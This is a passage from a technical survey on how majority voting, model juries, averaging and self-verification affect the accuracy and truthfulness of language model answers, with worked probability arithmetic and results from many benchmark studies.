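
A calculation can go wrong in many ways, so false results are often spread across many different answers. A popular misconception instead concentrates probability on a single false answer. In 2021, Lin and colleagues blamed this pattern for larger models' worse scores on *TruthfulQA*. Sharpening makes a model repeat the misconception more consistently. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that small models' answers to hard science questions can also concentrate on a single false answer.

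This is consistent with good calibration, because calibration is measured over a particular set of questions. A calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the questions where it is 70% confident. If someone collects those failures into a test, the model will look badly overconfident on it, and choosing its most probable answer will do worse than sampling at random. Filtering *TruthfulQA* against GPT-3 had some of this effect. Newer models have different weaknesses, so the test is less strongly selected against them.

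*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) measured how much the choice of decoding method matters for instruction-tuned models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave answers that were both true and informative to 61.1% of the 817 *TruthfulQA* questions. At temperature 0.3, which sharpens less than greedy decoding, it did so for 62.1%, a difference of 1.0 point (95% interval −1.5 to +3.5). Compared with greedy decoding, temperature 0.3 scored 0.6 points higher on TriviaQA, a test of general factual recall, and 0.2 points lower on HaluEval, another factual test. The *TruthfulQA* result is consistent with greedy decoding locking in some misconceptions, but the effect is too small to separate from noise. An instruction-tuned model's probabilities may already be so concentrated that the extra sharpening from greedy decoding changes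 few answers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of sharpening a base model from temperature 1.

More elaborate ways of changing token probabilities did no better. Earlier work had reported gains of 12 to 33 points on *TruthfulQA* from methods that use a model's internal layers to adjust its output, mostly on models with little or no instruction tuning. Sun's own versions of two such methods scored 1 and 2 points below greedy decoding on samples of 100 to 200 questions. Contrastive decoding, which favours tokens on which two distributions disagree, raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93% on 100 questions, but the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%, and the share that were both fell from 59% to 57%.

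Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score the most, by 12.0 points on 200 *TruthfulQA* questions and by 5.6 on TriviaQA. This does more than reweight answers to the original prompt, because a new prompt changes the distribution the answers are drawn from.

All of these scores depend on which language model graded the answers. The same greedy answers scored 61.1% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 50.6% with Qwen-235B and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct critiqued and revised its own answers, its score rose 3.1 points with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge but fell 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra. A one-point difference between two decoding methods is small compared with these differences between judges.

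## Choosing the answer most samples agree on

Selecting by text probability can miss a true answer that the model reaches by several routes, because it ranks each text separately. Majority vote counts all the samples that give the same answer, whatever their route, so the true answer can win even if the most probable single text is false. Voting needs only the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available.

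As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the model. With many samples, majority vote therefore returns the model's most frequent final answer, whether or not it is true.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, on which one random sample is right with probability $p$. A vote of five is right if at least three of the samples are right:

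$$P_5 = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

If each sample is independently correct with probability $p = 0.6$, the probability that most of five samples are correct is $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. At $p = 0.4$, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. On a test with equal numbers of questions at $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.4$, one random sample and a vote of five both score 50%.

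The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) states it, if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. By symmetry, it approaches 0 if each is right less than half the time. The table gives the percentage chance of a true answer.

| Votes | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.4$ | Equal mix of 0.6 and 0.4 | Equal mix of 0.85 and 0.4 |
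|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 35.2 | 50.0 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 25 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 50.0 | 57.7 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

In the last column, accuracy first rises because the easy questions improve quickly, then falls because the hard ones keep getting worse. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) works out which mixes of easy and hard questions produce this reversal. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that the effect of voting depends on how a model's success rate varies across questions, as well as on its average accuracy. For example, a vote over five samples adds eight points if the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question, but has no effect if the model is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest.

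In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judged whether coding agents' work met particular criteria. On the 80% of criteria that the model usually judged correctly, a majority vote of seven runs was right 99.6% of the time. On the other 20%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one run to 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. The same nine runs were used both to group the criteria and to supply the votes, so the result illustrates the arithmetic of majority voting more than it tests it.

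With more than two possible answers, the true one doesn't need half the votes. It only has to be more frequent than every other answer. Its lead is

$$\Delta = p(\text{true answer}) - \max_{\text{false } y} p(y).$$

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* that $2\ln(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples are enough for the vote to be right with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true answer's lead in probability over the next most likely answer. They also show that with $1/\Delta^2$ samples or fewer, the vote still has a substantial chance of failing in some cases. The square appears because the true answer's expected lead in votes grows in proportion to the number of samples $n$, while random fluctuations grow only as $\sqrt{n}$. For a 95% chance of success, the formula gives about 150 samples when $\Delta$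 is 0.2 and 15,000 when it is 0.02.

If the model gives a false answer more often than the true one, extra samples make the false answer more certain to win. The accuracy of a very large vote is therefore the share of questions on which the true answer is the most common. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and calls questions that attract false votes "deceptive".

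### Polling where nobody can check the answer

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful on questions whose answers can't easily be checked. They released the paper in February as *Consensus is Not Verification*, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

The experiments used five instruction-tuned open models, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, and four sets of yes/no or true/false questions. BoolQ tests facts, and Com2Sense tests common sense. The third set comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and the fourth covers events after the models' training data ended. Each model generated 25 samples per question at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

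They compared five rules. The first was majority vote. The second returned the answer given with the highest stated confidence, and the third weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The fourth weighted votes by how popular the model expected the answer to be. The fifth, Surprisingly Popular, picked the answer that got more votes than predicted. The table gives accuracy in per cent at temperature 1, averaged over four models for Com2Sense and five for the other benchmarks.

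| Question set | Questions | One random sample | Majority vote | Highest confidence | Confidence-weighted | Popularity-weighted | Surprisingly Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 64 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 50 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Future events | 100 | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 50 |

No rule beat a random sample on all four sets. Pooling all five models' votes, 125 per question, did not produce a consistent winner either. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and they were better at predicting how others would vote than at identifying the truth.

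The evidence against a small gain is weak, though, because the measurements are imprecise. On BoolQ, voting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but the 95% interval for the voted figure runs from 72% to 88%. The test on Humanity's Last Exam used 35 questions, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost three percentage points.

GPT-OSS-20B's large drop on Com2Sense, from 62.5% accuracy for a random sample to 38.9% for the vote, is also suspicious. A drop like this can happen if the samples are nearly unanimous when the vote is right and closely split when it is wrong. But resampling should often change the winner of a close split, and on Com2Sense the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. Part of the gap may come from how Denisov-Blanch and colleagues processed the answers, since they excluded unclear responses and counted ties as "false".

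Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, so it contains many questions that mislead models. This makes accuracy far below 50% on its yes/no questions less surprising. On the forecasting set, the models were at chance, so they had almost no advantage over guessing for a vote to amplify. That result is therefore little evidence about voting on facts that a model has learned.

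Yes/no questions make votes easy to count, because every sample goes towards one of two totals, but they also force all wrong samples to agree. A true answer with probability 0.4 loses a large yes/no vote, but it can win on an open question where the false answers are scattered. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues nevertheless describe yes/no questions as the most favourable setting for voting. Their study therefore supports doubts about voting on yes/no questions more than a general conclusion about truthfulness.

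### Surprisingly Popular

Surprisingly Popular comes from research on human crowds. Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% of people wrongly say yes, and 20% say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg. Each person also predicts how many will say yes. Those who say yes predict 95%, while those who say no anticipate the mistake and predict 80%. The average prediction is $0.8 \times 95 + 0.2 \times 80 = 92\%$. "No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no".

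Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, note that the surprisingly popular method provably finds the truth even when experts are a minority. But it needs experts who know the answer and foresee the majority's mistake. Samples from one model include no obvious equivalent of such experts, since they all come from the same weights. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected the predictions with a separate prompt, which asked what percentage of language models would answer yes, so a sample that answered "no" had no forecast of its own to contribute.

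Their account of how the rule did on Humanity's Last Exam is inconsistent. In the main text, they report that reversing the rule's choices gives 80% accuracy, so the rule itself was right about 20% of the time. This fits the results for individual models, which range from 8% to 29%. In an appendix, however, they credit the rule with large gains on the same questions, which their own results contradict. The high accuracy from reversal is also not specific to Surprisingly Popular, since majority vote was right on 19% of these questions and reversing it would have scored about 81%.

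*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found the rule no better than majority vote for language models. It suggests that models, being more capable than human crowds, have less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits. But on Humanity's Last Exam the bias was strong and the rule still failed, so the missing expert minority explains that result better.

### Correlated errors

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute these failures to correlated errors. Repeated samples from one model are normally independent when the question is fixed, but their errors are correlated across questions. A wrong first sample suggests that the model tends to get that question wrong, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

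In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement on wrong winning answers can be explained by a model's preferences among answers. They estimated those preferences for each question from some runs, then simulated independent draws from them. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of GPQA questions, and 59–78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. Allowing preferences to vary from run to run could account for the rest in GPT-4.1. A wrong answer can therefore win the vote even when samples are independent, and drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the model's preference.

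Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Zhang, Tang and their co-authors cite an agreement rate of 60% when two models are both wrong. Two models choosing evenly and independently among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

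Shared training data could explain this, since the models may have learned the same misconceptions. To test whether models can agree without shared knowledge, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no choice was correct. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance predicts, with a Cohen's κ as high as 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Cohen's κ accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick B would not be enough to produce this result. The models must have responded to the strings in similar ways.

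This control shows that models can agree without any knowledge of an answer, but it doesn't show how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause. The models could simply be choosing an option letter that occurs in the string.

### Voting works in mathematics without a verifier

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that aggregation succeeds in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers. That is true of methods that use a verifier, but majority vote only counts answers, so whether a verifier exists doesn't affect its result.

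They drew 200 samples for each of 128 MATH problems and found that plain voting, which picks the most frequent answer, was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. These figures don't show how much voting helped, because they don't include the accuracy of a single sample. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the usual improvement from voting at 5–20% on tests that include school mathematics, school science and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

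Voting improves on a single sample only if the true answer is the most common one on enough questions and samples vary enough that any one of them is often wrong. Long calculations often meet both conditions, because mistakes in them tend to produce many different wrong answers.

Even in mathematics, a model's most common answer can be false. On AIME, this happened on 3.9% to 75.8% of problems, depending on the model. The vote itself doesn't use a verifier, but being able to check answers may help indirectly, because developers can train a model on checkable problems until the true answer comes up most often on more of them.

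### Hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, from August 2026, tested voting on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

Both can happen because the losses are usually smaller than the gains. Suppose the true answer has probability 0.2 on two questions, where a false answer is the most likely, and 0.45 on a third, where the true answer is the most likely. One random sample is right 28% of the time on average. A vote over very many samples lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the first two questions and raises it by 55 points on the third, for an average of 33%. Voting therefore helps a little over the whole test, but it more often hurts on a single question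 that is hard for the model.

Agreement among samples did not identify the questions where voting helps. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. A rule that stopped at eight samples when at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took all 64, used fewer samples but did not improve accuracy. The probability of the answer letter did not help either. In Qwen's samples, the chosen letter had a probability near 1 even when it differed from the majority answer, and among answers to the same question, correct ones had no higher probability than incorrect ones.

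These models are small, and with a stronger one the true answer would be the most common on more of the questions. But a stronger model can also repeat its remaining errors more consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course had drawn from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, at 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less often, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 52% against 48%.

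Agreement among samples was still some evidence that the majority answer was right. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Users may be able to use agreement to decide when to abstain or check further, but agreement alone doesn't justify trusting an answer.

Some of the agreement did not depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them. Voting cannot remove a preference for a position if every sample is drawn with the options in the same order. Other errors were more stable. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who tested it, although a few of those questions seemed ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

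### Little noise to remove

Voting can also have almost no effect when a model's samples already agree. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared majority vote with the greedy answer on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. Across eight models, mostly with 20 samples per question, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 80.0%, and the share of answers that could lead to serious harm fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. The average confidence score, computed from how consistently the samples agreed, was 96.7%.

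Outside information raised accuracy much more than voting did. When the same team gave 34 models a short explanation written by a clinician, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%. This is an upper limit, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, but it shows how much room for improvement voting had left.

Results on legal documents are similar. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. One model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, gave the same answer in all twelve calls for every item, so voting could not change its decisions.

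### Juries of different models

When one model repeatedly gives the same false answer, other models may not. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew twelve candidate answers from Qwen3-235B for each question. Four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, then each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. The most common answer among the four determined which candidate to return. This method still reweights Qwen's answers, but it uses information from other models to do so.

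The table compares the jury with a vote among the twelve candidates and with the best of four verifiers trained to grade reasoning. Coverage is the highest score any method can reach by selecting from these candidates. Figures are percentages.

| Test | Majority vote of 12 | Best trained verifier | Jury | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
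| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The jury matched or beat every trained verifier on all four tests. Its lead over the strongest verifier could be due to chance on MATH500 and GPQA, and was only one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025. Its gain over plain voting on AIME 2024 was clearer, at six problems out of 30.

A jury can do better just because it includes stronger models than the one that produced the candidates. Liu separated this effect from that of diversity by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, at equal panel size and average accuracy. The panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families, so a jury reduces shared error but leaves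 much of it.

Liu also gives a formula for how often all $M$ members agree on the same false answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a member is right on a given question, and $s$ the chance that a wrong member gives the most attractive false answer. The rate is

$$s^M\,E\big[(1-p)^M\big],$$

where the average runs over questions. Suppose that on some question each of four members is wrong 80% of the time and 90% of the wrong answers are the same misconception. All four then agree on it with probability $(0.9 \times 0.8)^4$, about 27%. On a yes/no question $s$ is 1, because there is only one wrong answer. This helps explain why pooling models did so little for Denisov-Blanch and colleagues.

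Answers were unanimous but wrong on none of the AIME problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Shared factual errors or faulty answer keys seem more likely to explain the MMLU-Pro rate than Liu's suggestion that its ten-option format makes wrong answers coincide, because GPQA has only four options yet a lower rate. On the GPQA questions that Liu inspected, the models had all applied the same textbook convention or rule of thumb.

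The size of these gains may not carry over to other set-ups. Liu's four-model panel, used on its own, scored 37% on GPQA Diamond, but Ding measured 63% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample of 48 of the questions. Something in Liu's set-up may have held the models back. A jury may also fail to beat its best member. Liu found that this happens when the members differ greatly in strength, and in the radiology study, ensembles of three models were on average slightly less accurate than their strongest member. A jury is most useful when nobody knows in advance which model is best.

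### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical questions, one can average the samples instead of voting. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate eight quantities, such as how many units of blood are donated each day. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error on all eight quantities for GPT-5 and Gemini and on seven for Claude. The average can be a number that no sample contained, so averaging is not strictly reweighting.

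The direction of the result follows from arithmetic. For estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a true value $t$ with average $\bar{x}$,

$$|\bar{x} - t| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i - t|,$$

so the error of the average can never exceed the average error of the individual estimates. The experiment could only show how large the reduction is, which depends on how far the errors fall on both sides of the truth. Gemini's estimates of blood donations did, and its average error of 17% fell to 1%. Claude's estimates of one share price were all too low, so averaging left the error at 22.6%.

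Pooling models can help for the same reason. On the cost of rebuilding New York's subway, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to guess too high and Claude too low. In a pool with ten answers from each, the typical answer was off by 110%. The average of the pool was off by 72%, but the average of Claude's answers alone was off by 41%.

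## Asking the model to judge its own answers

Voting and averaging use only the final answers. If one sample out of eight is right and five share a mistake, voting returns the mistake, even if the model would have spotted it on rereading the answer. In self-judgement, the model rereads each candidate answer and scores it, and the scores are used either to weight a vote or to choose which candidate to return. This adds no outside information, so if it beats the model's most frequent answer, the gain comes from latent knowledge.

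### Why checking might be easier than answering

Solving a sudoku requires a search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Similarly, you can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, or a program by running it. In these cases, the question contains all the information needed to check the answer.

A model can't check its answer to a factual question like "How long is a goldfish's memory?" by working it out again, so it has to judge the answer with the same training that produced it. If that training taught it the wrong answer "three seconds", it may well find that answer convincing.

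Checking can still help with some facts. A candidate may conflict with something else the model knows, as when it names someone who died in 1990 as the winner of a prize for work done in 2010. Recognition may also be easier than recall. Reading "three seconds" might lead the model to recall articles that call it a myth, when the question alone did not. But neither helps much with a wrong name that is obscure and plausible.

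*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain by using their own verification to reweight their answers. Qwen-2 models correctly answered a fair number of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Self-verification improved no model's accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and sometimes lowered it.

### Three ways to ask

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Computing it takes only one extra generated token per candidate, and the score is finely graded even though the reply is one word. However, it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

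A stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model itself writes, such as "80 out of 100" or "very likely". This method works with any model, but most candidates tie if the model writes "95" for nearly all of them.

In a written check, the model examines each candidate's reasoning or claims before giving a verdict. This uses far more tokens, but it lets the model do new work. A model checking a sum can redo it, so a written check in mathematics may partly be another attempt at the problem. Checking an isolated fact involves much less new work.

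### The 2022 experiments

Most later work on P(True) builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), filling in a missing word (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programs (HumanEval). They sampled answers from each model at temperature 1, then prompted it with the question, one of its own answers, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) was the probability the model assigned to "(A)".

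The 52-billion-parameter model gave noticeably higher scores to its correct answers, but with a fixed prompt the scores were poorly calibrated. Typical answers scored close to 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above that, right or wrong. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt improved calibration much more than it improved the separation between right and wrong answers. Answers that scored above 50% were substantially more accurate than the average answer, and the gap grew with model size. Smaller models' answers were also easier for models of every size to judge, which suggests that a model's own mistakes are relatively hard for it to recognize.

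The model judged its answers better when it was also shown some of its other samples. For example, one prompt asked who was the third president of the United States, listed James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", then asked whether James Monroe was right. Showing five samples improved judgement significantly on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on school mathematics and programs, where answers are long. The list lets the model compare alternatives, but it also shows that Jefferson came up twice. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agreement among the samples, which a vote already uses.

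Kadavath and colleagues took one random answer per question and kept only the questions where that answer scored above 50%, so the model did not choose among its candidates. A judge can do well at this just by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. They also trained a judge that gets only the question as input and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. It separated TriviaQA questions that the model usually gets right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question from the first group scores higher than one from the second, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This judge cannot be used to select an answer, because it gives every candidate for a question the same score.

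This may be why self-evaluation looked promising on trivia in 2022, while *Mind the Gap* found almost no gain from it on similar questions.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone choose between two candidates. Suppose instead that the model gives 12% to every true answer and 11% to every false one. These numbers are far too low, but they have perfect discrimination, meaning that they rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Taking the highest-scoring candidate therefore returns a true answer whenever the candidates include one.

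Kadavath and colleagues found that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a preference-tuned model. Doing the same to P(True) would not change which candidate scores highest, so better calibration need not improve selection.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compared four scores as weights in a vote. They drew 30 responses per question from nine instruction-tuned models, on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and a collection of reasoning puzzles. They measured each score's calibration and how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question.

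| Score | Calibration error, after rescaling | Correct response scored higher | Plain votes needed to match 10 weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Text probability, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful. Ranking the four scores by usefulness gave the same order as ranking them by how well they separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. P(True) was the best of the four, but its 62% is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

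Weak discrimination can still help a vote, because the weights add up over many samples. With enough samples, a weighted vote returns the answer with the largest

$$p(y)\,\bar{w}(y),$$

where $\bar{w}(y)$ is the average weight of the samples that give answer $y$. With the weights from the earlier goldfish example, "months" beats "three seconds" by 0.24 to 0.20, although a plain vote over many samples would return the misconception. The judge doesn't have to be right about each sample. But "three seconds" is the more common answer by 5 to 3, so the judge has to favour "months" by more than that on average, and one that only just prefers it changes nothing here.

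Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the four kinds of score clustered to different degrees, so they weighted each response by $\exp(c/T)$, where $c$ is its score, and tuned $T$ on a tenth of the questions. A large $T$ gives the plain vote, and a very small one returns the single most confident response. With ten samples, weighting by P(True) gave a relative accuracy gain of 1.1% over the plain vote, roughly from 70% to 70.8%. The main benefit was needing fewer samples.

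On harder problems P(True) has done worse. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics contests and a set of olympiad-level science questions. Within a single question, the AUROC of P(True) averaged about 0.57 across the twenty model-test pairs, ranging from 0.44 to 0.72. The average was 0.53 for confidence that the models stated on a scale from 0 to 100. With Ministral3-14B, the AUROC of P(True) was below 0.5 on all four tests, so selecting answers by P(True) would favour wrong ones.

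Checking whether these models repeated an answer worked better than asking them to rate it, at least for problems with long workings. Iwase and colleagues cut each response off three quarters of the way through and let the model finish it again. On the science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reached the same answer 66% of the time if the original was correct and 22% if it was wrong. Scoring answers by whether they reappeared gave an average AUROC of about 0.69. The method doesn't suit one-word factual answers, which have no workings to cut.

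### Letting the model pick

One can also show the model all its candidate answers and let it choose, instead of weighting a vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this method with voting, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions, read them all in one prompt and named the one it judged most likely to be correct.

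The table compares its choice with a majority vote over the same eight solutions. The last column compares that choice with a vote that uses as many generated tokens as the whole procedure, including the check. Accuracies are percentages, differences are in percentage points, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model and test | One random sample | Model's pick of 8 | Vote of the same 8 | Pick minus vote | Pick minus equal-cost vote |
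|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | −8.0 [−13.3, −3.3] | −7.7 [−13.3, −2.2] |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | −11.3 [−17.3, −6.0] | −8.1 [−14.2, −2.1] |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | −5.3 [−10.7, −0.7] | −4.9 [−9.9, −0.2] |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | −17.3 [−24.0, −11.3] | −14.1 [−20.0, −8.4] |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | −2.0 [−5.3, +0.7] | −2.6 [−5.8, +0.4] |
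| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | −1.3 [−4.7, +2.0] | −2.4 [−6.2, +1.2] |

When the model read eight solutions and chose one, its pick scored below the vote in all six settings. The pick was little better than a single random sample, beating it by at most 3.4 points and scoring lower in two settings.

At 7 billion parameters, the gap between self-judging and voting was small enough to be due to chance. Results did not improve steadily with size, since the largest loss on MATH-500 came at 3 billion. Mirzaei also tested only one wording of the request, and a prompt that scores candidates separately might do better. The smallest model chose the first solution listed about three quarters of the time, a position bias that has little to do with mathematics. In a separate test, when asked whether its own answer was correct, it said yes every time, so its judgments could not distinguish right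 answers from wrong ones, regardless of calibration.

### A stronger checker

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, varied only the judge. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four solutions each to problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and JEEBench, which draws on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half were original problems and half were altered versions, many of which could not be solved by the method the original suggests.

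When the four solutions disagreed, a checker read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing how many votes each answer had. It had to quote the facts each solution relied on, assess whether the solution used them properly, and label the solution sound or flawed. A fixed rule then returned an answer whose solution was labelled sound, or the majority answer if there was none. The checker was either the model that wrote the solutions or the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

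| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 85.1 | 51.6 | 20.5 |
| Majority vote of 4 | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Same model checks | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B checks | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judges freely | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Coverage | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Self-checking scored 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points lower than the vote, although the JEEBench loss could be due to chance. The stronger checker gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points with the same prompt and rule. It gained more when it could reason freely and name a winner, so the elaborate form of the check limited its gains.

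Agrawal and colleagues report that models judged their own derivations sound about ten times as often as the independent checker did. On GSM8K, that ratio is possible only for wrong derivations, because the checker accepted 87% of the correct ones. In one altered problem, the pay is $4 for each mowing after the first four. The model quoted that condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

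The cost of such approvals depends on how strong the vote already is. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{judged sound} \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{judged sound} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, a "sound" verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $\Lambda$, as long as the verdict's errors are unrelated to the vote. On the GSM8K problems set aside for development, an answer with three votes out of four was correct 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5), and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time (odds of 0.11). $\Lambda$ must therefore exceed 32 for a "sound" verdict to lift a single-vote answer above a three-vote answer. If the votes split two, one and one, $\Lambda$ must exceed 9.7 to lift a single-vote answer above the two-vote answer. In a two-against-two tie, any $\Lambda$ above 1 is enough.

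When the models judged their own answers, their ratios were 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, which is only enough to break a tie. GPT-OSS-120B's ratios were 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9 on the three tests.

Those ratios add outside information because they draw on the larger model's mathematical ability. GPT-OSS-120B had also solved every altered problem while the test was being built, which gave it an advantage, but using it still gained 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points on the original problems. A more serious limitation is that nobody measured how well GPT-OSS-120B would have answered the original problems itself. If it would have scored higher than any of these selections, a user would do better to ask it directly.

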